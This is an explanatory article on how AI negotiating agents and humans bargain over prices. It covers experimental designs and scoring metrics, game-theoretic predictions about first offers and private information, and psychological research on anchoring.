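# First offers and unequal information when AI agents negotiate

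## How a price negotiation is set up and scored

In a price negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on the price of a good. Economists and psychologists have studied such bargaining for decades, and two of their oldest questions are whether naming a price first helps a negotiator and whether knowing more than the other side does. Since about 2024, researchers have run the same kind of bargaining with language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to read the negotiation so far and choose what to say, offer or accept.

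Firms and consumers have begun using software to negotiate for them. In 2022 Walmart started using an automated platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not feasibly handle one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that argue over bills by phone for customers or run outbound sales for salespeople. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that automated tools on Facebook Marketplace manage price inquiries and draft offers for users. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents closed 186 deals over employees' real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total. If some agents bargain better or know more than others, their clients will pay less and other people will pay more.

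### A used camera

Suppose a seller will take no less than $60 for a used camera and a buyer will pay no more than $110. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both parties better off than no deal. The $50 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the deal. The price determines how the parties split the surplus but not its size, and each party's fraction is its surplus share.

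| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $70 | $10 | $40 | 20% | 80% |
| $85 | $25 | $25 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | $40 | $10 | 80% | 20% |

Suppose the seller makes the first offer, asking $130, which makes it the first mover. The buyer answers with $50. Neither figure could be the final price, since $130 is above the buyer's limit and $50 is below the seller's, but neither party knows the other's limit. The seller then comes down to $116. This move towards the buyer's offer is a concession of $14. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measure a concession as a share of the distance between a party's previous offer and its own limit. The seller's first offer was $70 above its limit, so it conceded 20% of that distance. A buyer who goes from $50 to $62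 also concedes 20%, although the step is only $12.

If the buyer or seller walks away, or time runs out, the negotiation ends in an impasse. Neither is poorer than before, but they lose the $50 surplus they could have shared. An impasse is a failure only when there was a surplus to lose. If the buyer's limit had been $50, no price would have suited both, and walking away would have been the right result. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, 200 of the 600 product listings have no mutually acceptable price, and the agents have to find that out for themselves.

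### What it can mean to know more

In bargaining over a price, "the better-informed side" can have at least three different advantages, and an agent can have one without the others.

The most obvious information advantage is knowing the other side's limit. A buyer who has learned that the seller would take $60 can offer $65 with some confidence, and can discount the seller's claim that anything under $90 would be a loss. A party without this knowledge must rely on a prior, which is the range of values it thinks the limit could take and the probability it assigns to each. For example, the seller might think the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from $60 to $140. Experimenters control who has the advantage through what they write in each agent's instructions. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, compare four conditions: both agents know both limits,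 only the buyer does, only the seller does, or each knows only its own and has a prior over the other's. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, add an intermediate condition in which the agents learn that a mutually profitable price exists, but not the other's limit. When they inform only one agent, they don't tell the other that its opponent has been informed. The uninformed agent therefore has no particular reason to be on its guard, which makes this a milder test than facing an opponent known to be well informed.

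A different advantage comes from a secret about oneself or about the good. Suppose the camera's shutter sticks in cold weather and only the seller knows. The buyer would pay up to $110 for a working camera, but the limit for this one might be $70. The true surplus would then be $10, and a price of $85 would leave the buyer with a loss, so the secret affects more than how the surplus is divided. Secrets about oneself include a seller's need for cash by Friday or a shop's forecast of how many units it will sell. One's own limit is ordinarily secret too, so in most experiments both sides start with some private information (something relevant to the deal that only one side knows). Behaviour can reveal these secrets, as when a seller in a hurry drops the price quickly.

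The remaining advantage is knowing what one's own client wants, an advantage that hardly arises when people bargain for themselves. An agent can't observe this directly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes the model as relying on stand-ins for a user's preferences, inferred from prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic data. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) adds that people may be unable to put their preferences fully into words. For example, a camera buyer might tell the agent "up to about $100" but be willing to pay $110. If the final price is $105, the agent walks away from a deal its client wanted.

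In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each gave away a book and sent a Claude agent to trade for another. After a five-minute chat with its client, the agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the client's on 61% of pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents did not know about the participants. Most laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving the agent an exact price limit, so they probably make delegated bargaining look easier than it is.

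### How an agent enters a negotiation

The experimenter gives a language model its stake in a negotiation through the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Erdogan and colleagues use a fairly bare prompt, which contains the rules, the agent's role, its private limit and the formula for its payoff (for a seller, the price minus its cost). It also includes the prior, under which each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100, and anything the agent is allowed to know about the other side. The stated objective is to maximise the agent's own expected payoff, with no extra reward for agreement or fairness. On every turn the model receives all of this again, together with the dialogue so far, the offer on the table and the number of messages left. It returns a decision, a price if it is proposing one, a message to the other side, and a short rationale that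 the other side never sees.

Other prompts tell the agent how to bargain. Bergemann and colleagues include expert negotiation advice in theirs, such as opening aggressively and pacing concessions. This is a sensible way to build a good bargainer, but when an agent with this prompt opens high, it is unclear how much of that comes from the model and how much from the advice.

Free conversation also makes it hard to tell when an agent has made an offer. A buyer's agent might write, for example, that it "might see its way to $90 for the right camera". Researchers therefore keep binding offers separate from talk, so that a computer can score thousands of negotiations without anyone having to interpret the chat. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, did this with labelled fields. In their early and much-copied template, a seller who values an object at 40 units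 of an invented currency and a buyer who values it at 60 have ten rounds to negotiate, and neither knows the other's valuation. Bergemann and colleagues have their agents call separate functions to make an offer, answer one, send a message or quit.

In most of these experiments the agents take turns, and the message limit matters a good deal. Erdogan and colleagues allow two, four or six messages, and the last one can only accept or reject. With two messages, the opening price is therefore a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller asks $105 for the camera, the buyer can only accept or reject that price. They also run every pair of limits twice, once with each side opening. Bergemann and colleagues always have the seller post a listing price first, so it is hard to tell from their data whether an advantage comes from selling or from moving first.

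Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead have both agents submit a number and a message at the same time, in each of up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. For example, if the buyer bids $90 for the camera and the seller asks $80, the price is $85. Because neither agent moves first, the design is useful for studying the effects of information but not the order of moves.

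### Who plays against whom

In self-play, copies of one model take both roles. Because both sides are equally skilled, self-play can show whether buyers do better than sellers, first movers better than second movers, or informed agents better than uninformed ones. It can't show whether the model is a strong or weak bargainer, because the two copies' shares in a completed deal always add up to 100%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran all their comparisons of off-the-shelf models this way.

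Comparing models requires cross-play, in which different models negotiate with each other. Bergemann and colleagues paired five models (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3) in every combination and in both roles, including self-play. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A model's average in cross-play depends on which opponents were in the tournament.

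*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that dependence by replacing the opponent with a program whose limit, urgency and concession rules are fully specified. A language model only puts the program's moves into words. Each of the 13 models tested negotiated with the same 1,800 simulated opponents, so differences in the results come from the models themselves. The drawback is that nobody knows how closely the program resembles the people or agents that a deployed negotiator would face.

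### The scores, and an average that misleads

The simplest score is the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. Recent models reach a deal nearly every time one is possible, so the deal rate no longer distinguishes them. Among the agents in TERMS-Bench that closed at least 97% of feasible deals, the average fraction of the surplus taken ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. When no surplus exists, a high deal rate is a bad result because at least one side must have agreed to a loss in each deal.

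Total gains are the sum of what both sides receive, usually given as a percentage of the maximum possible. For a single good, this measure adds little to the deal rate, because every sale of the camera between $60 and $110 creates the same $50 surplus. It is more useful when the surplus varies from case to case, or when the parties trade several goods and can agree to a poor exchange.

Some studies instead count wins, where a win means getting a larger payoff than the opponent. This ignores the size of the gain. In a resource-swapping game, Bianchi and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 won 76% of games when it moved second against Claude-2.1, while Claude-2.1 won 72% when it moved second against GPT-4. But Claude-2.1 had the higher average payoff when moving second, 2.45 compared with GPT-4's 1.38.

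To capture agreement and balance in one number, Erdogan and colleagues use a normalised Nash score, after the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. It multiplies the two sides' gains and scales the result so that an even split scores 1. With buyer's limit b, seller's limit s and price p:

Nash score = 4 × (b − p) × (p − s) / (b − s)²

For the camera, a price of $85 scores 4 × 25 × 25 / 2,500 = 1. Both $70 and $100 score 0.64, $62 scores about 0.15, and an impasse scores zero. The score falls slowly as the price moves away from the middle and quickly near either limit. It doesn't show which side did well, and an average is even less informative, because 0.64 could mean that every camera sold for $70, or that 64% sold for $85 and the rest did not sell.

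Surplus share is the most direct measure of who takes more, but many studies average it only over completed deals, because an impasse has no price from which to calculate a share. This average can favor a dealer who makes less money overall. Imagine two dealers who each try to sell 100 such cameras, all with the same limits. One holds out for $100 and sells 50, while the other settles for $88 and sells 95. Over completed deals, the tough dealer has a share of 80% and the easier one 56%, but the tough dealer has made 50 × $40 = $2,000 and the easier one 95 × $28 = $2,660. The comparison is even more misleading with real opponents, whose limits differ, because the tough dealer's completed sales will tend to be to buyers with high limits.

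The remedy is to count every impasse as a gain of zero, which is equivalent to multiplying the share per deal by the deal rate. In TERMS-Bench, this removes GLM-5.1's lead over Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 took 0.721 of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 0.699 for Claude Opus 4.6, but it closed 95.1% of feasible deals, compared with 99.3%. Overall, GLM-5.1 scores 0.686 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.694, a difference well within the margins of error.

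Vaccaro and colleagues ran about 120,000 negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents, using prompts written by competition entrants. Agents with warmer prompts claimed less value in the deals they made but reached deals more often, and they finished with more points overall in negotiations over several issues.

The model that does better in completed deals sometimes still does better when failures are counted. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, GPT-4o-mini gave buyers a larger share of completed deals than GPT-5.2 did when the retail price was 120. It failed to reach a deal 15.4% of the time and made irrational deals 11.8% of the time, but after accounting for both, its buyers' expected profit was still $2,782, compared with $2,059 with GPT-5.2.

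## What bargaining theory predicts about moving first and knowing more

Economists have worked out how two perfectly rational bargainers would divide a surplus under different rules, and researchers use the results as benchmarks for AI agents. If a seller will accept no less than $60 for a camera and a buyer will pay no more than $110, the standard models put the price anywhere from $60 to $110, depending on the rules.

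Each model's prediction is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. The models leave out anchoring, the effect of an initial number on later judgements. An opening price matters in these models only because the other side would lose something by refusing it or because the other side learns something from it.

### A single final offer

Under the simplest rule, the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller who knows the buyer's limit asks for $110, or a cent less, and gets the whole $50 between their limits, because a rational buyer prefers a tiny gain to none. If the buyer makes the offer instead and knows the seller's limit, the price is $60.

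Now suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from $60 to $140. A price p sells with probability (140 − p)/80 and brings the seller p − 60 when it does, so the seller's expected gain is:

(p − 60) × (140 − p) / 80

The seller's average gain is largest at a price of $100, halfway between $60 and $140. At that price the camera sells half the time for a gain of $40, so the seller gains $20 on average. Buyers who accept have limits between $100 and $140 and gain $20 on average, or $10 when failed negotiations are counted as zero. Together the two sides average $30. The average available gain was $40, because the average buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $60. The other $10 is lost when the buyer's limit is between $60 and $100, since these buyers would have paid more than the seller's limit but less than the asking price.

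Learning the buyer's limit would therefore double the seller's average gain, from $20 to $40. But this knowledge helps only if the seller makes the offer. If the buyer makes the final offer, it offers $60, and even a seller who knows the buyer's limit can only accept or reject that price.

Samuelson (1980), in *First-Offer Bargains*, analysed the same rule when each side is uncertain about the other's limit. Sellers ask for more than their limit, buyers offer less than theirs, and making the first and final offer is always an advantage. A side that is more optimistic about its opponent's limit also makes an offer further from its own. For example, a seller who thought the buyer's limit lay between $80 and $160 would ask $110 instead of $100. The same calculation gives a benchmark for AI agents. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message negotiations, where each limit is equally likely to fall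 anywhere from 20 to 100, a rational seller with a limit of 40 would ask 70.

All of this depends on the offer being final. In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) doubt that bargainers can often commit to a final offer. The other side can dismiss an ultimatum as bluster unless the person making it would want to carry it out. In an experiment, the software enforces the last offer, but elsewhere a seller's agent that has called $100 its final price can still send another message.

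### Taking turns when both limits are known

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled two players who take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, with no limit on the number of rounds and so no final offer. Each player knows everything about the other, including how much the other dislikes waiting. In the best-known version, a discount factor between 0 and 1 measures this dislike. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar gained one round from now is worth 90 cents today.

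Let d1 be the seller's discount factor and d2 the buyer's. Let x be the share the seller keeps when it proposes, and y the share the buyer keeps when it proposes. The seller has to leave the buyer just as much as the buyer could get by refusing and proposing next, discounted for the wait. The buyer has to do the same for the seller. That gives two equations:

1 − x = d2 × y

1 − y = d1 × x

Solving them gives the share of a seller who moves first:

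x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

For the camera, with its $50 surplus, the formula gives these prices:

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's share | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | $86.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 66.7% | $93.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 90.9% | $105.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 18.2% | $69.09 |

If both discount factors are 0.9, the buyer gains $23.68 by accepting $86.32. If it refuses, it can propose in the next round and keep $26.32, but that is worth only 0.9 × $26.32 = $23.68 today, so it has no reason to refuse. The two sides therefore agree on the first offer. Patience can also matter far more than who moves first. An impatient seller who makes the first offer to a patient buyer can get less than a fifth of the surplus.

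The first mover's advantage comes entirely from what the other side would lose by waiting one round. When both discount factors are 0.5, the price is $93.33 if the seller opens and $76.67 if the buyer does, a difference of almost $17. At 0.9 the difference is $2.64, and at 0.99 it is about 25 cents. Binmore and colleagues point out that who goes first no longer matters once the time between offers is negligible. Differences in patience still matter even then. If the seller discounts the future at 10% a year and the buyer at 20%, the seller gets two-thirds of the surplus.

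Language-model agents answer in seconds, so opening should be worth almost nothing to them in Rubinstein's game. But most experiments have a deadline, which can give a large advantage to the side that makes the last offer. Suppose there can be only three offers, from the seller, the buyer and the seller again, with both discount factors at 0.9. The seller would take everything with the last offer, so in the second round the buyer has to offer the seller 90% and keeps 10%. In the first round the seller therefore needs to offer the buyer only 9% and keeps 91%. If the bargaining stopped after two offers, the buyer would make the last one and the seller would get only 10%. In Erdogan and colleagues' design, the side that opens also makes the last offer at all three lengths, since it sends the first of two messages, the third of four and the fifth of six. If both sides knew each other's limits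 and delay didn't reduce the value of a deal, the opener should take the entire surplus because it also makes the last offer.

The discount factor can also represent the risk that talks break down. A 10% chance that each refusal ends the talks for good has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides. This interpretation suits AI agents better, since waiting does not obviously harm a program.

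An alternative deal helps a negotiator only if it beats what they would get from bargaining without it. When delay does little harm and both sides are equally patient, the camera sells for about $85. A buyer who could get an identical one elsewhere for $100 gains nothing by mentioning it, because nobody would give up a $25 gain for a $10 one. If the other camera cost $75, the price would fall to $75.

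The predictions are less stable when each round of delay has a fixed cost. If a round costs the seller $1 and the buyer $2, a seller who makes the first offer gets the whole $50. If the costs are swapped, the same seller gets $1.

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) used Rubinstein's formula to judge agents running on Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They kept the buyer's limit fixed and varied the seller's. Under the formula, the seller's share of the surplus depends only on the two discount factors, so it should not change with the seller's limit, and it stayed roughly constant. They had given the agents no discount factors, so they estimated the factors that would explain the prices. When they told an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, its estimated discount factor fell. The constant share is only weak evidence of strategic reasoning, because an agent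 that aimed for 55% of the surplus out of habit would produce the same result.

### When only the buyer's limit is secret

The seller in the earlier example knows only that the buyer's limit is between $60 and $140, but suppose it can make more than one offer. If the buyer refuses $100, the seller will suspect a lower limit and want to try a lower price. Economists call this screening. The seller sorts buyers by starting high and lowering the price, so that those with high limits buy early and pay more. But a buyer willing to pay $110 can anticipate the price cut and may wait for it.

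Suppose the seller can make two offers and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. Its best strategy is to ask for about $97 first and then about $94. Only buyers with limits above roughly $128 accept at once, while the buyer with a limit of $110 waits and pays $94. The seller averages $18.62, less than the $20 it made when it could make only one, final offer.

Against a naive buyer, who accepts any price below its limit without thinking ahead, the same seller would ask about $112, then about $86, and earn nearly $26 on average. So haggling raises the seller's profit if the buyer doesn't anticipate a later price cut, and otherwise reduces it. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), a survey of the field, gives the corresponding general result that a seller who can commit to a price should set one and never lower it.

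By contrast, Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful strategies among their five models screened opponents through a sequence of offers, opening aggressively and then conceding at a measured pace. Their setting differs because both sides had secret limits and both made offers. Still, the result looks more like bargaining against naive opponents than against ones that foresee the next concession.

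A seller who can keep making offers may lose nearly all its bargaining power. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good could not keep its price high if it could change the price often, because customers would wait for the next cut. Economists later proved versions of this claim, called the Coase conjecture, for bargaining with a single buyer. Ausubel and colleagues give figures for a seller who makes all the offers, assuming an interest rate of 10% a year and a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from the seller's own limit up to some maximum. By those figures, the camera seller would open at about $63 if it could make an offer every week and about $61 if it could make one every day. More frequent offers hurt the seller because the buyer loses less by waiting for the next one. If everyone knew that the buyer's limit was at least $80, the price would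 fall towards $80 instead of $60.

The conjecture assumes stationarity, which roughly means that the buyer judges each price on its own and ignores how the seller has behaved before. Ausubel and colleagues show that without this assumption, a seller in the camera example could open near $100, lower the price very slowly, and average close to the full $20. The seller would avoid a sudden cut because it would convince the buyer that more were coming. Ausubel and colleagues think it is wrong to rule out such behaviour by assumption, and I see no reason why an agent with a reputation across thousands of sales should act as if its past didn't matter.

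The informed buyer can also make offers, as in the alternating-offer game of Grossman and Perry (1986), *Sequential bargaining under asymmetric information*. In equilibrium, buyers with a lot to gain accept the seller's opening price. Those with a moderate gain refuse it and make a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Those with little to gain make an offer they know the seller will refuse, and the process starts again. Ausubel and colleagues object that an equilibrium of this kind does not exist when the parties lose little enough from delay.

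They describe a more drastic result, the silence theorem, which applies when little is lost by waiting another round and again assumes stationarity. A buyer who makes a serious offer reveals that its limit is fairly high, and the seller can then hold out for about half the surplus. A buyer who makes only hopelessly low offers looks like one with a low limit and sees the price fall. Every informed buyer therefore does better to reveal nothing, and so not to name a realistic price first, on the principle that "anything you say can and will be used against you". With limits spread evenly and interest at 10% a year, this holds whenever a round takes less than 21 months.

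Bargainers can signal their limits by delaying. Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let a player choose how long to wait before replying. A buyer with a low limit loses less by waiting than one with a high limit, so a long silence is believable evidence of a low limit. Ausubel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and its union, in which a union leader says that a month on strike might convince him the company had no more to give, but five days would not. The model's weak point is that the seller cannot interrupt the silence, although both sides would gain by settling as soon as the buyer had signaled its limit.

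*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) extended the idea to cases where both bargainers have private information, and found that those who expect large gains concede earlier. A language-model agent loses nothing by pausing, so a pause should not convince anyone that it has little to gain. Refusing an offer can still be informative if it risks an impasse, because an agent that expects a large gain from a deal would lose more if talks failed.

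### When the secret is about quality

The side that knows more about a good can end up with no deal. Suppose used cameras are worth anything from $0 to $100 to their owners, depending on their condition, with every value equally likely. Each camera is worth 50% more to a buyer, but only the owner knows its condition. At a price of $60, only owners who value their cameras at $60 or less will sell. Those cameras are worth $30 on average to their owners and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses $15 on average. At any price up to $100, the buyer gets an average of 75 cents' worth of camera for each dollar, so it refuses to trade, even though every camera is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

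George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, asked which trades a more elaborate procedure could make possible. In the camera example, no procedure would help. Ausubel and colleagues show that no trade takes place under any voluntary procedure unless the buyer values each camera at twice what the owner does. The owner would be better off if neither side knew the condition. The camera would then be worth $50 on average to the owner and $75 to the buyer, and any price in between would suit both.

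### When both limits are secret

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied bargainers who each know only their own limit. Both sides make offers simultaneously and any trade happens at the midpoint, as in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, but there is only one round and no messages.

Put both limits on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. In the most efficient equilibrium, a seller with limit s and a buyer with limit b submit:

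Seller's offer = 2s/3 + 1/4

Buyer's offer = 2b/3 + 1/12

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's only if b − s is at least 1/4. Suppose both camera limits could lie anywhere from $40 to $140, so the two trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. A seller with a limit of $60 asks $78.33, and a buyer with a limit of $110 bids $95, so they trade at $86.67. If the buyer's limit were $80, it would bid $75 and there would be no deal, although a trade would have produced a surplus of $20.

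The bargainers still realise about 84% of the possible gains, because the deals they lose are the least valuable ones. The buyer's limit exceeds the seller's half the time, but a deal goes through only when the gap is at least 1/4, which happens 9 times in 32. They therefore close just 56% of the worthwhile deals. An agent with that rate would score very poorly on most benchmarks, even though two rational bargainers would do no better under this rule.

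These strategies require both sides to walk away even when their offers have revealed that a deal would benefit them, which real bargainers may be unable to do. In a game with repeated rounds, the temptation to try again changes what each side should offer first, so the formulas are only a rough guide to Miceli-Barone and colleagues' game. But repeated rounds don't necessarily waste more of the surplus. Ausubel and colleagues report that when one side makes all the offers, some equilibria capture a share of it arbitrarily close to the same 84%.

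Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can produce a deal every time one is worthwhile, unless an outsider puts in money. The result holds when the buyer's and seller's limits are independent and it is uncertain whether the buyer's is higher.

The proof in Ausubel and colleagues' survey shows how much money a mediator would lose by removing both sides' reasons to lie. The mediator asks each side for its limit and arranges a trade whenever the buyer's is higher. The buyer has no reason to lie if its answer cannot change the price it pays, so the mediator charges it the seller's limit, $60. For the same reason, the mediator pays the seller the buyer's limit, $110. Each side gains $50, the full difference between their limits, and the mediator loses $50.

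The mediator can't cover the loss by charging an entry fee. A buyer with the lowest possible limit, $40, expects no gain and would refuse to pay, and so would a seller with the highest possible limit, $140. The mediator doesn't know who has these limits, so it can't charge anyone. A different scheme wouldn't help, because every scheme that gives both sides reason to report their limits honestly and makes all the worthwhile trades gives each side the same expected gain as this one, apart from a fixed fee. The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, since the equilibrium of any bargaining game amounts to a rule that turns two limits into an outcome.

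The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that the seller's highest possible limit is below the buyer's lowest, because a fixed price in between always works. It also doesn't apply if the limits are correlated, and full efficiency may then be possible. Erdogan and colleagues' agents fall under this second exception when they learn that a profitable price exists, because each agent can then infer something about the other's limit from its own. The efficiency loss also shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join the market.

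Agents can also exceed the theoretical limits on trade by not being rational in the theory's sense. Deng and colleagues found that their uninformed agents traded about 92% of the time, compared with an upper bound of around 74% from related models. The theorem still holds because it applies to bargainers who misstate the prices they would accept whenever doing so benefits them. Agents that hold out less will close more deals, but a more strategic opponent could take advantage of them.

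### One camera under different rules

The table gives the predicted price for the original camera when the buyer knows the seller's limit of $60. When the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit of $110, it knows only that the limit is between $60 and $140.

| Who makes offers | Does the seller know the buyer's limit? | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller, one final offer | Yes | $110 |
| Seller, one final offer | No | $100 |
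| Seller, up to two offers, discount factors of 0.9 | No | $94 |
| Both in turn, seller first, discount factors of 0.9 | Yes | $86 |
| Both in turn, buyer first, discount factors of 0.9 | Yes | $84 |
| Seller, every week, under the Coase conjecture | No | $63 or less |
| Buyer, one final offer | Yes or no | $60 |

Moving first is an advantage when the other side would lose a lot by refusing the opening offer. Making that offer is worth up to $50 if it is final, and less than $3 if the other side can counter it and lose little by doing so. A first-mover advantage among agents that reply instantly and have no deadline would therefore need another explanation.

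A bargainer gains most from knowing the other side's limit when it can also make a final offer. Keeping its own limit secret can help it just as much. When offers come quickly, the buyer pays about $85 if both limits are known, but no more than $63 if only the buyer's limit is secret and the Coase conjecture holds. A secret about quality can instead hurt the bargainer who holds it, by preventing a deal.

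Theory gives no single answer when bargainers have secrets and can make repeated offers. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* notes that early work found a vast number of equilibria even when only one side had a secret. Researchers got sharper predictions by restricting what the players could do or believe, but the predictions depended on the restrictions. Impatience usually hurts a bargainer, but Cramton (1984), an earlier paper also called *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, cites a two-period model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which a player can benefit from a higher cost of delay.

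## How a first offer shapes the price when people negotiate

A perfectly rational buyer would ignore an opening price unless refusing it had a downside or it revealed something about the seller. Real people find numbers harder to ignore. *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) describes a classic experiment in which psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. First they spun a rigged wheel of fortune, which always landed on 10 or 65, and asked each person whether the true figure was higher or lower. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

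An opening price can influence a buyer in the same way, but people often confuse the claim that a more ambitious opening offer brings a better price with the claim that a negotiator does better by opening than by waiting. Suppose the camera's seller, who would take $60, cautiously asks $80 just as the buyer was about to offer $85. The seller might well have done better by asking $130, but would also have done better by waiting for the buyer's offer. The evidence that the size of an opening offer matters is much stronger than the evidence that making the first offer is an advantage.

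### From the offer to the deal

Suppose the seller asks $130. The leading explanation of how this affects the buyer is selective accessibility. The buyer considers, perhaps without noticing, whether the camera could be worth $130, and looks for facts that fit, such as the sharp lens, the clean body and the model's good reputation. The buyer decides that $130 is too much, but those facts are now easier to recall than the worn strap. The camera therefore seems more valuable than before, and the buyer counters with $75 instead of the $50 it had in mind. If they then meet halfway, the price is about $102 instead of $90.

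*When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (Galinsky, 2004) describes a test of this effect on experts. Customers took a used car in need of repairs to German mechanics, suggested a value and asked for an estimate. The mechanics valued the car about DM 1,000 higher when the customer suggested DM 5,000 than when the customer suggested DM 2,800. In another study, estate agents who inspected a house gave higher valuations when its list price was higher. They denied having used the list price and cited features of the house instead, as one would expect if the price had drawn their attention to those features.

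An older explanation is insufficient adjustment. The buyer starts at $130 and works down, stopping at the first price that seems plausible. If anything from $60 to $100 seems plausible, the buyer stops near $100. The opening price affects where the search begins but not what the buyer thinks of the camera. If this explanation is right, trying harder should help, because the buyer would keep adjusting and move further from the anchor. But Orr and Guthrie report that paying people for accuracy has mostly failed to reduce anchoring, and that anchoring can occur even when no adjustment is required.

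A number can pull a judgement towards it, and the pull is stronger when the number measures the same thing as the judgement. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres, then asked some to estimate its height and others its width. The 150 metres affected the estimates of height much more.

Some of the first offer's effect on the price may also be reasonable. A number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations, but a seller may know what cameras sell for. Oesch and Galinsky, in *First offers in negotiations*, note that a negotiator often has no other evidence of the opponent's limit and uses the first offer to estimate it. So a buyer who pays more after hearing $130 hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

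### Changing what the recipient thinks about

If a first offer works by bringing to mind facts that support it, thinking about facts that count against it should weaken its effect. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, tested this in three experiments in which pairs of MBA students bargained over a single price, face to face or by email. The researchers varied whether the buyer or the seller made the first offer and what the other negotiator concentrated on. The side that made the first offer got the better price, unless the recipient was thinking about the other side's alternatives, the other side's limit or the recipient's own target price.

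*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) puts these results on a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If camera prices had a standard deviation of $10, a g of 1 would mean that first movers did $10 better than second movers on average. The table also gives the correlation between the first offer and the final price, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together in a straight line.

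| Experiment | What the recipient focused on | Pairs | First mover's advantage (g) | Correlation of first offer and price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing specified | 19 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | Opener's alternatives | 19 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Opener's target | 16 | 1.47 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Opener's limit | 16 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Own alternatives | 20 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Own target | 20 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

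The three high correlations are converted from g values in Petrowsky and colleagues' appendix. The appendix seems to have swapped the two conditions in experiment 1, so the table uses Orr and Guthrie's figure of 0.30 for recipients who thought about the opener's alternatives. Experiment 1 measured the advantage in counteroffers, while the other two experiments measured it in final prices.

Galinsky and Mussweiler's conclusion that the change of focus eliminated the effect of the first offer is probably too strong. With 16 to 20 pairs, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.45 to 0.5 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the remaining correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 could easily reflect a real effect. But they are far below 0.80, and the pattern repeats in all three experiments. A buyer who hears $130 should think about what the seller would settle for and about their own target price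 from before the offer.

### Does knowledge or experience protect people?

Orr and Guthrie combined 19 results from 16 articles in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between the anchor and the outcome was 0.497. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes with variation in the anchor, about 25%, which is large by the standards of social science.

Orr and Guthrie also translate the correlation into money, writing that each extra dollar in the opening offer goes with about fifty cents in the final price. A correlation alone can't show this. If opening offers varied twice as widely as final prices, a correlation of 0.5 would mean 25 cents on the dollar. In one of the included studies, William Bottom and Paul Paese told buyers of a used truck that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 from someone else. The average prices were $18,110, $18,742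 and $19,733, so raising the rival bid by $5,000 added $1,623, or about 32 cents per dollar. The rival bid was also not an opening offer, and a rational buyer would take it into account, so not everything that Orr and Guthrie count as anchoring is a bias.

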